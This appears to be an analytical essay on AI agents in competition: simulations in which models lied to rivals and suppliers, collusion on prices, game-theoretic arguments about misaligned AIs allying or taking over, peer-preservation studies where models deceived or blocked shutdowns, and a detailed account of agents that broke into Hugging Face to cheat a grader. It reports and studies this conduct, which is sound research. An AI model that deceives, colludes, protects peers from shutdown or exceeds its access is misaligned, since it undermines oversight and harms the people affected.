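About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes. Most concerned past events, such as whether the sender had already paid for some goods. An agent could have checked any claim about a payment in its bank records, and in 73 per cent of the false ones it had looked at those records within the previous day. Li and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning behind 131 false claims, and their main classifier found no plan to deceive in any of them. Such summaries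 can leave out a plan, but it seems fairest to treat 12.6 per cent as a rate of unreliable or improper messages. Without the false factual claims, the rate falls to 4.4 per cent.

Agents kept 57 per cent of the promises they made in misaligned emails to send money or goods, compared with 32 per cent of those in ordinary emails. The first figure is based on only 58 promises, but a rival that judged its partners by whether they delivered what they promised might have preferred the manipulative ones.

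Misconduct also seemed to spread between agents. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one back. This would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 15 per cent. The study cannot establish that the first email caused the second, though the pattern remained when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour. If the effect is causal, a misaligned competitor could make a market worse without winning it, by leading its rivals to misbehave too.

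More capable models did not behave noticeably better or worse, and they did not single out weaker ones. Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by how much they earned when running a business alone, and found almost no correlation between rank and the rate of misaligned emails (−0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1). With only 12 models, though, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison also leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no solo run and had the highest rate of misaligned emails, at 38 per cent by its own classification.

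The same 12 models earned an average of $1,447 among rivals and $3,076 alone, and nine of them did worse with competitors. Four businesses sharing one group of customers would each be expected to earn less, so the difference doesn't show that misconduct lowered profits. It also doesn't show that competition made the models misbehave more, because an agent with no rivals has nobody to send such emails to.

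Li and colleagues do not test whether the agents that sent more misaligned emails made more money. The nearest evidence is the ranking of models by solo profit, which suggests that models that are better at running a business don't have a greater tendency to mislead rivals. But a model's solo earnings are weak evidence of whether a particular lie to a competitor was profitable.

### Did the dishonest agents earn more?

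Results from individual models give some idea of what misconduct is worth. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that in the solo version of the simulation, a model runs one business for a year, some suppliers are adversarial, and the score is the average over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500.

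Opus 4.6 also cheated. Claude World, a third-party site, reports that it avoided paying refunds, which by the model's own account saved hundreds of dollars over the year. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 per cent price cut. The savings on refunds were a small part of $8,000, but the discount could have mattered a lot. If a drink costs $1.50 and sells for $2.50, a 40 per cent cut in its cost raises the profit from $1.00 to $1.60. It is unclear how much of the discount came from lying, because an honest buyer who collected real quotes from other suppliers might have got one too.

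In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain News. The site was relaying remarks by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5 and so had an interest in this account.

Two months later, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model negotiated deceptively, which the earlier Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing. Fable 5 invented a competing quote to pressure a supplier, planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, and was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose fixing prices. According to a one-line summary by the news tracker Distill Intelligence, it nevertheless underperformed.

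A round in July showed no clear link between breaking agreements and making money. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one of its two breaches, Sol undercut a minimum price it had proposed itself, which was disloyal to its rivals but good for customers buying drinks.

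Claude Opus 5's highest average balance, $11,182, was its average over five runs on its own, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present the figure as the result of competition, which makes the worst offender look like the winner. Opus 5 fabricated bids to get better terms from suppliers, so its lies may have contributed to the record, but it didn't set the record by beating honest rivals.

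All these comparisons mix conduct with skill. If Opus 5 is better than Kimi K3 at predicting demand, it will earn more whether or not it keeps its word. A cleaner test would run the same model many times under two sets of instructions, one of which forbids lying, and compare the profits. The difference would be a direct estimate of the alignment tax in that market.

### How large was the alignment tax?

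Two of the experiments allow a rough estimate of this kind. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, the careful agents used 443 tokens per question at the end and the careless ones 160, so being careful cost an extra 283 tokens. It also raised accuracy from 10 to 94 per cent. Suppose a single market charged for tokens, fined agents 500 for errors, and paid enough per answer to keep both types in business. If buyers checked a fraction *v* of the answers, careful agents would earn more when

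500 × *v* × 0.84 > 283,

which means that buyers would have to check at least 67 per cent of answers. This is a separate calculation, not a result from the paper, and agents in a mixed market might find a compromise between the two types.

If fines were larger, buyers could check fewer answers. With a fine of 5,000, they would need to check only about 7 per cent. But an agent with 1,000 units cannot pay 5,000, so raising the fine above 1,000 would not deter it further. Fines therefore work best when the system or its owner has a lot to lose. They would do less to deter a rogue system with little money and no owner.

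Honesty seems to have been only a small disadvantage in the sales experiment. After text feedback, 2.6 per cent of Llama's pitches contained a false claim. If Llama had discarded these pitches and lost every one of those contests, it would still have beaten its untrained version at least 53.3 per cent of the time. An honest seller could thus have kept more than half of the 5.9-point gain, and probably nearly all of it, because a truthful replacement would sometimes win. The same method gives no useful limit for Llama's campaign statements, because 6.4 per cent contained disinformation, which is more than the whole gain of 4.9 points.

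These estimates leave out the cost of finding the false claims, and they count only those GPT-4o could recognise. They also cover only small models trained to write short messages. An agent that negotiates for months has many more chances to gain from lying, and checking its statements would take more work.

### What a simulated year leaves out

Honest or careful work clearly earned more in only one of these experiments, the arithmetic market where somebody checked every answer and fined mistakes. Careless work earned more when buyers paid without checking, and deceptive bidding appeared to earn more when the client had to rely on what bidders said. The vending-machine results fall between these cases. Agents met the same rivals repeatedly and could remember who had cheated them, but they could not take anyone to court.

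A longer relationship may itself reduce misconduct. In Li and colleagues' data, the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days, enough to leave them at roughly a quarter of their original level by the end of the year. The researchers had expected a rise, because agents have less reason to protect their reputations as a fixed final day approaches. Some agents had gone bankrupt by then, but the survivors also behaved better than they had earlier. Agents may have tried tricks on their rivals at first and later settled into a routine. If so, experiments that last only a few exchanges will overstate how often agents cheat.

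Models may also behave differently when they realise that nothing is at stake. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then looked for a deniable way to do it. It apparently suspected that its customers were not real. This suspicion could make it behave worse than it would in a real shop, or better if it also suspected that researchers were reading its messages.

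The most important omission is probably repeat business. Suppose lying raises a bidder's chance of winning a client from 20 to 50 per cent, but the client discovers the lie and leaves after one contract. For every 100 clients approached, the liar gets 50 contracts. An honest bidder wins 20 clients, and gets more work than the liar if those clients place more than two and a half contracts each on average. Many real businesses depend on clients who return far more often than that.

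Honest bidders lose this advantage if the client never discovers the lie, or if the dishonest bidder can return under another name. An unknown agent can change its name more easily than a company that sells a well-known model.

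## Would misaligned systems find allies?

Rivals are less likely to stop a misaligned system if some of them would rather help it. Many of the systems that obey the law today may have bad aims of their own but have had no good reason to act on them. If one system went rogue, the others might oppose it, join it or stay neutral.

### Shared faults and shared aims

Companies that train their models in similar ways may give them the same faults. Suppose ten companies each have one model, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of a particular serious fault. If the faults arise independently, the chance that all ten models have it is one in 10 billion. If the fault comes entirely from a training method that all ten companies use, the chance is 10 per cent. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

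Misaligned copies of a model share the same fault, but they are natural partners only when they want the same thing to happen in the world. The paperclip-making copies that Mijic's critic described would have a reason to help each other. But if each copy wants a high score for its own work, the copies may be rivals.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of online posts, argues that unaligned AIs may well benefit humans overall, because they could trade with people instead of fighting them. In discussions under the posts, Barnett has also said that future conflicts will probably be among AIs, with some humans on each side, rather than between AIs and humans.

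A critic agreed that rogue AIs would probably look for human partners and that some human groups would accept them, but thought the AIs that had not gone rogue would still be misaligned and might not mind which side won. The critic also argued that if an AI escaped from OpenAI and allied itself with North Korea, this would be a failure of alignment, since the developer never wanted the AI to leave. Barnett replied that such an AI might be perfectly aligned with North Korea. He thought that wars mostly come from the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace, and that agents with very different values can live together under the same laws.

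Barnett may be right about that, but someone has to defend the laws. He thinks AIs would have a selfish reason to defend property, because each model becomes obsolete when a better one arrives. An AI that helped take wealth from humans who could no longer compete would set a precedent for how it is treated once it is obsolete. The critic expected this reason to disappear once somebody solved alignment, because AIs could then build successors that shared their aims, so they would not need a general rule to protect them from the next generation.

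### Why they might combine, and why they might not

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* described advisers whose different faults cancel out. Some people hope to control very capable AIs similarly, by having them supervise one another. AIs that are misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too, so each should be willing to report the rest.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an online essay, argues that this plan would fail. All the AIs would benefit from ending human oversight, and could divide the gains afterwards. If they reasoned very similarly, each might predict the others' decisions, and they could reach a bargain without discussing it. They might also read one another's code to check that the others intended to keep their word. Or they could build a successor whose aims were a weighted average of theirs and give it all their resources, so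 that none of them could cheat later. Humans could not join such a bargain, because they don't know how to write down their own values or verify an AI's values.

The essay's main argument is simpler and doesn't depend on any of this. Even if two colonial powers hate each other, they negotiate far more easily with each other than with the tribe whose land they want. A tribal leader who tries to play them off against each other will be slow to understand what is happening, and the powers may settle their differences at the tribe's expense. Similarly, AIs could exchange many offers in the time it takes a human to read one.

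A commenter objected that colonial powers had fought each other all over the world and that tribes took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, apparently in part because of the allies they chose. The essay's author asked how often the colonised ended up better off for taking sides. The commenter conceded that they generally had not, but thought that AIs with some concern for humans would form a coalition, much as the democracies did in the Second World War. The remaining AIs might then form a rival coalition, held together only by necessity.

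Competing companies' AIs would also have trouble inspecting one another, because the companies keep their models' weights secret. Even stolen weights might not reveal much, since researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from them. Another commenter pointed out that companies can erase an AI's memory after each task, which would make a long conspiracy much harder. That would suit a system that checks building plans, but an agent that runs a business for a year has to remember what it has done.

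An AI could not go to court if a partner broke its promise. It could refuse to deal with that partner again, as Chassang's farmers do, but this would be a weak threat after a successful takeover, when the partner might control everything.

Misaligned AIs can have reason to cooperate even when their goals conflict. Suppose that two AIs each want to control the whole world, and humans offer neither of them anything. If they overthrow the humans together and toss a coin for control, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting what it wants instead of no chance, so both prefer this to the present arrangement. But humans can also make offers, and one of the AIs might do better by helping them against the other.

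### A promised share or a payment now

A rogue system usually has little to give an ally except a promise. Suppose it asks a law-abiding system for help and offers a tenth of a future worth 1,000 units, or 100 units. The plot has a 10 per cent chance of success, and if it succeeds, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rogue will keep its word. The promise is then worth

0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 units.

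The other system's owner offers 8 units for reporting the plot. If the system is 90 per cent sure of receiving them, this offer is worth 7.2 units, so it should report. It has a further reason to report if it would lose its present income after a failed plot.

A small change in trust can reverse the decision. If the two AIs could inspect each other well enough to make the rogue's promise certain, that promise would be worth 10 units, and the system should join the rogue. It should also join if it were only 60 per cent sure that its owner would deliver the reward, which would then be worth 4.8 units. A company that wants AIs to report plots therefore needs a reputation for keeping its promises to them.

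The size of the prize matters even more. If the future were worth a million units instead of 1,000, the same promise would be worth 5,000, and no ordinary payment could compete with it. Payment works best on an AI with modest wants. Barnett said in one of the discussions that he would prefer a 99 per cent chance of controlling 1 per cent of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of controlling 90 per cent, although the gamble gives about nine times as much on average. A small payment would satisfy an AI with similar preferences, but an AI that valued the trillionth paperclip as much as the first would take the gamble.

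Plots are also more likely to be exposed as they grow. Suppose a rogue system needs help from 20 others, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8 to the power 20, or about 1 per cent. With only five helpers, it is about 33 per cent. But if the 20 helpers are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance of silence is 80 per cent. Real copies would not always agree, because they receive different instructions and see different things. Still, a plot is much easier to keep secret when a company uses the same model for its AI workers and their supervisors.

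### Would rights make trade more attractive than conflict?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give misaligned systems something to lose. Owners can now switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, so an AI with aims of its own may see an advantage in attacking first. Humans who realise this have a reason to act before it does, and neither side can rely on the other's promise of peace.

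Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Humans and AIs could begin with small exchanges, in which neither would lose much if the other cheated. As the exchanges continued, each side would lose more future trade by attacking. The AI would not need to share human values for this to work.

Such an arrangement might hold if the AI expects to gain more from peaceful trade than from an attack. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success and would bring the AI 100 units if it succeeded, so its expected value is 20 units. Trade brings the AI 3 units a year, starting now, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the arrangement will end for good. The AI can then expect 30 units from trade, so it should keep the peace. If the chance of the arrangement ending is 25 per cent a year, the AI can expect only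 12 units, and attacking looks better. If a developer replaced its models every year, each would have very little future trade to protect, unless it could leave its property to someone who would go on pursuing its aims.

The most serious objection is that rights would also let misaligned systems grow rich lawfully. They could borrow, enforce contracts and build a reputation in their own names, without the disadvantages of operating illegally. In the example, if wealth raised the AI's chance of a successful attack from 20 to 35 per cent, an attack would be worth 35 units and trade only 30. Trade would keep the peace at first, but the wealth it produced would later make an attack worthwhile. Humans who foresaw this might not want to start trading, since an AI that is gaining power cannot easily commit to accepting the same terms later.

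Employers could reduce this danger by paying an AI in something other than flexible influence. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips could receive paperclips, which are of little use in a coup. But an employer would first have to know what the AI wanted, and an AI planning a coup would have a good reason to ask for money instead, since it could use money to prepare.

Other critics fear that AI rights would make dangerous systems harder to shut down. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari among them. They answer that Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't raise this problem, because it would give AIs a legal status like that of companies, which a state can dissolve.

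The case is harder if the law recognises an AI as a natural person, which Alexander and Simon do not propose for current systems. They argue that a court could still allow such an AI to be suspended with its weights and memory preserved, much as the law allows people to be quarantined. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also favours pausing a system over destroying it. Alexander and Simon add that a system with rights might cooperate with a shutdown it would otherwise resist.

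These replies are more about whether a state may lawfully stop an AI than about whether it could. Legally dissolving a company does not recover money it has already spent or switch off copies of the AI in another country. A rich system could also lobby against the laws that let governments dissolve it.

### Paying for disclosure

A narrower proposal is to pay AIs for admitting that they are misaligned, or for working honestly despite it. Another participant in the discussions under Barnett's posts sketched how this might work. The developer would explain the situation to the AI and offer to pay it later if better methods of checking showed that it had rarely or never cheated. A foundation legally bound to pursue the AI's interests would hold the payment, perhaps as shares in the developer. Committed advocates of AI rights would run the foundation so that the developer could not quietly take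 the money back.

This addresses some of the worry about enrichment, because the AI would gain no influence while it was dangerous. But the AI would have to believe the offer, which is hard because its developer controls almost everything it sees. The participant suggested discussing such deals publicly, early and often, since the consequences of a widespread discussion would be very hard to fake. An AI might also fear that admitting its aims would lead the developer to train them away, so the foundation would have to serve the aims the AI had when it made the deal.

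False confessions could also be a problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems are misaligned, and the offer persuades half of them to admit it. If 2 per cent of the other 9,900 also confess, perhaps because they think the developer wants to hear it, the developer will get 50 true confessions and 198 false ones. It would do better to reward something it can check, such as the location of a flaw the AI had hidden in a program.

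Paying AI systems to report other systems has the same problem, because humans have to be able to recognise a true report. If they can't, an AI that sets out to mislead them may offer more convincing evidence than an honest one.

### Collusion on prices

Price-fixing is a simple case of agents combining at someone else's expense. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which GPT-4 decided how much each of the five firms would produce and invest. In three experiments, average prices were 12 to 32 per cent higher than in the Nash outcome, in which no firm could earn more by changing only its own decisions. Every firm earned at least as much as it would have in that outcome.

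More sellers seem to make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices were 22 per cent higher with two language-model agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Collusion broke down entirely when the agents faced simpler programs that learn prices by trial and error, because those programs could not interpret the agents' signals. The two papers give quite different figures for five firms, so the design of the market must matter as well as the number of sellers.

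Whether agents collude also depends on communication and oversight. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in markets where buyers and sellers both make offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept colluding despite it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents colluded more steadily after repeated improvements to their instructions, and continued to do so in new markets with different demand.

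High prices alone do not prove that agents have formed an alliance. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may also charge too much because they have misread their market, whereas a cartel needs members who will respond to a price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable. There is some evidence of enforcement in earlier research described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), where agents' written plans and later prices suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

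The experiments show that language models can find a common interest without a contract or a court. But these agents were doing roughly what a profit-seeking owner might want, so the experiments do not test whether an agent would betray its owner to help another agent.

### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* comes closer to testing this. Researchers gave eight models ordinary assignments, such as managing files on a server or grading another AI's work, where doing the job properly could lead to another model's shutdown. The models knew about their past dealings with this "peer", but nobody told them to protect it. All eight sometimes did so against their instructions, by giving false information, interfering with the shutdown or saving a copy of it.

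The behaviour was more common when the peer had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99 per cent, but it also occurred when the model recognised the peer as uncooperative. According to the Hungarian newspaper article *„Nem hajtom végre ezt a parancsot”* (Magyar Nemzet, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash blocked the shutdown of a familiar model in 99.7 per cent of cases. These figures are for particular models in particular situations, so they do not show how often a typical agent would protect another.

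Of these experiments, the grading task comes closest to testing whether one AI will report another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models pretended to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching, but protected the peer when they thought they were alone. A company that relied on such a model to inspect its other AIs might get false reassurance.

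Some of the models may have acted this way because they treated deletion as a serious and irreversible harm, or because they were following a familiar story about machines that protect their own kind. A model that refuses to delete another might still report it for stealing. But if a rogue system only needs another model to delay its shutdown, that model's motive matters little.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models acted as if they cared about other models' welfare. Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern, for instance by supporting an agent that expressed distress. It helped more when it had less to lose by helping. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models of their own family. Cassel and colleagues warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely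 to cooperate. They say it is unclear whether it contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of 1,206 agents joined that attack, according to *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026).

### How strong is loyalty to a group?

Other experiments suggest that loyalty among models is fairly weak and depends on circumstances. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed to the majority 13.3 per cent of the time when they were told nothing about who the others were, and 16.7 per cent when the majority belonged to their own group. The comparable increase in an experiment with humans was from 32 to 58 per cent. Ten of 12 models conformed more to a majority from their own family, but chance could explain the average difference. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that giving agents an identity in their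 instructions made teams cooperate less.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, investigated the source of such favouritism by placing 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group labels. The agents played ten rounds of a point-sharing game, then made separate decisions about members of each group. They favoured their own group mainly because they had seen its members favour each other.

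When Chen gave the 15 OpenAI models an invented history in which everyone shared equally, their favouritism almost disappeared. When the history showed their own group favouring the other group, the models favoured the other group too. Stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group when the two conflicted. These results are encouraging for developers because they can control much of what their agents see of one another. But agents that see a few others breaking the rules to help each other might learn to do the same.

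Her results are less encouraging for plans to pay agents to become informers. Payment did not persuade agents to leave a group that had already formed, although some weaker models left when another group simply invited them. The agents were playing for points in a short game, and a real offer might persuade them more easily. If the result holds outside the game, a company should make its offer before its agents have worked together for long.

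## What real agents did in 2026

In most of these experiments, the agents could not harm anyone outside the experiment. In July 2026, however, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details.

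### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some of the usual safeguards to reveal their full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

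Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks asked other agents for help by leaving a message in a store of software packages that they all used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

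Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret codes without exploiting the flaws. They could have submitted these codes and received full marks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the grading worked.

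An AI system classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), similarly describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

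### What the agents gained

The attackers ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private collections of code, and found passwords and keys to other services. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also took over computing capacity that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and used it to reach the internet.

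This was flexible influence, and the agents had gained it without money or legal standing. But they did not use it to make money, and it did not help them with the grader. One leading agent had hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test, but it appeared to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store and used them to regain administrator access to the store. They then gained control of one of OpenAI's groups of cloud computers. So a misaligned agent whose run ends after a few days may leave behind something useful to later agents, even if it cannot copy itself.

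### Why so many joined

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. These agents were not representative of AI agents in general. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board, and those that did had usually gone looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so they were already the most likely to join.

The attackers were also very similar. About 95 per cent of them ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were not competing for high scores either. One agent's success took nothing away from another's, and a method for fooling the grader would have helped them all.

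Besides sharing information, some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One leading agent appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed the grader would fail them anyway, so they were often giving up less than it seemed. But one agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed after deciding that its own chances of success might already be close to zero.

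The agents therefore found allies without paying them or promising them a share of anything. This is more worrying than the laboratory experiments on collusion, where agents had profits to gain, though it may reflect how OpenAI trained these models. Cooperation did not always go smoothly. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name, after which several agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

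### Refusals, and the absence of any alarm

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued to use stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, and asked the message board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and it was never sent. In this case one AI system did restrain another, although the agent that objected had itself found the passwords and the flaw that started the attack.

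No agent told a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases where an agent considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there instead.

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than one in a thousand. Each agent's chance of alerting someone must have been much lower than 1 per cent, or the agents' decisions must have been closely linked, as might be expected of copies of a model in the same situation. Developers therefore cannot rely on a large conspiracy of AI agents to expose itself. But these agents had no obvious way to report misconduct and no reward for doing so, so the attack is a poor test of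 proposals that would provide both.

### Did ideas spread instead of agents?

In Chassang's farming game, a successful agent takes over new farms and passes its principles on to them. In *Interactive Alignment*, he acknowledges that this did not happen in the Hugging Face attack, since the reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves. He thinks that ideas spread between them instead, and he calls these ideas memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for pieces of culture that spread from mind to mind. In his reading, the message board and some visible successes allowed agents that had strayed from their task to win others over.

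The reports support the claim that ideas spread, and they show that an idea can spread widely among agents without being useful to them. The agent that started the board passed its research, including the false belief about a strict grader, to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer had a much larger computing budget and then organised hundreds of agents around that belief. The belief hurt the agents' scores, because without it they could simply have submitted their codes. They kept it because they had no safe way to test it.

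It is harder to show that an idea spread by imitation, because copies of one model often solve the same problem in the same way. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they learned it from each other. As the board became crowded, some agents created "mailboxes" where others could leave them messages. The first mailbox stayed empty. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. Many hours after that, another agent inspected a mailbox and decided to adopt the convention. Wijk and colleagues call this the earliest clear case of copying their search found.

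Chassang's account also needs to include training. In May, agents in training at OpenAI had already left one another notes asking for missing files. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some improvised communication of this kind. It had also rewarded some successful cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack.

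This resembles dog breeding more than the spread of ideas, except that the breeder was selecting for a trait it did not want. Boudry argues that developers retrain the models they catch deceiving. That is a good defence only when developers catch the deception, but OpenAI discovered many of these cases after the attack.

It also explains why deleting the agents' messages did not solve the problem. OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but agents used a new method to build another within two days. Chassang compares ideas that pass between agents to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance between bacteria, sometimes across species. He recommends that laboratories trace whatever a misbehaving agent leaves behind and block other agents from accessing it. This would have helped on 19 July, when agents found the old files,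 but it cannot remove a habit that a model learned in training.

The attack gives less support to Chassang's hope that agents might police one another for the benefit of humans. The agents on the board developed rules about who could change shared files and when others could object, but these rules protected their joint project. The reports describe no agents refusing to work with others because of the attack on Hugging Face.

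### Who stopped them

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out important security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. On 13 July, the agents that were still active found that their access no longer worked.

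By then the attack had lost much of its force. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs unexpectedly. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone did this to stop the attack. It is therefore unclear how much further the agents would have got if they had all kept running until Hugging Face locked them out.

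AI systems helped the defenders, but as tools that people used, not as rivals protecting their own interests. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with some of the best commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. With it, staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

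This was an alignment tax that fell on the victim. The attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards, while the models that refused to help followed theirs. Hugging Face suggests that defenders prepare a capable model of their own in advance, but does not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards. Developers could also reduce the tax by giving verified security teams wider access.

OpenAI could have switched its agents off at any time, but was slow to realise that it should. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation where agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the new message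 board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

On 19 July, six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face, an alert about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems led the company to act. The next day, investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, and within a week it had shut down the research model and ended its training. Transparency therefore did not protect anyone until someone understood the warnings and was willing to interrupt useful work.

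OpenAI argues that its ordinary products are much safer than the agents in this test. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for a commercial coding product cut the rate at which models broke into off-limits systems by more than 99 per cent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These are the company's own results, and it tested the reviewer on an attack it already knew about. It does not report how often the reviewer would also stop harmless work.

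AI reviewers may not be impartial. The outside investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They did not notice it lying, but could not rule it out. Their findings about motives and deception may therefore be too charitable to the agents.

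Reviewers also depend on accurate records. Agents planted false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The entries were all small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, and very rarely wrote about hiding anything from humans. An agent trying to mislead humans could have used the same ability more carefully.

### Other incidents

Models from developers other than OpenAI also misbehaved. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, the maintainer of an open-source project stopped an agent through ordinary review by rejecting its malicious code. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

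METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents show that such behaviour is not limited to one company or a brief period. The count does not establish how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

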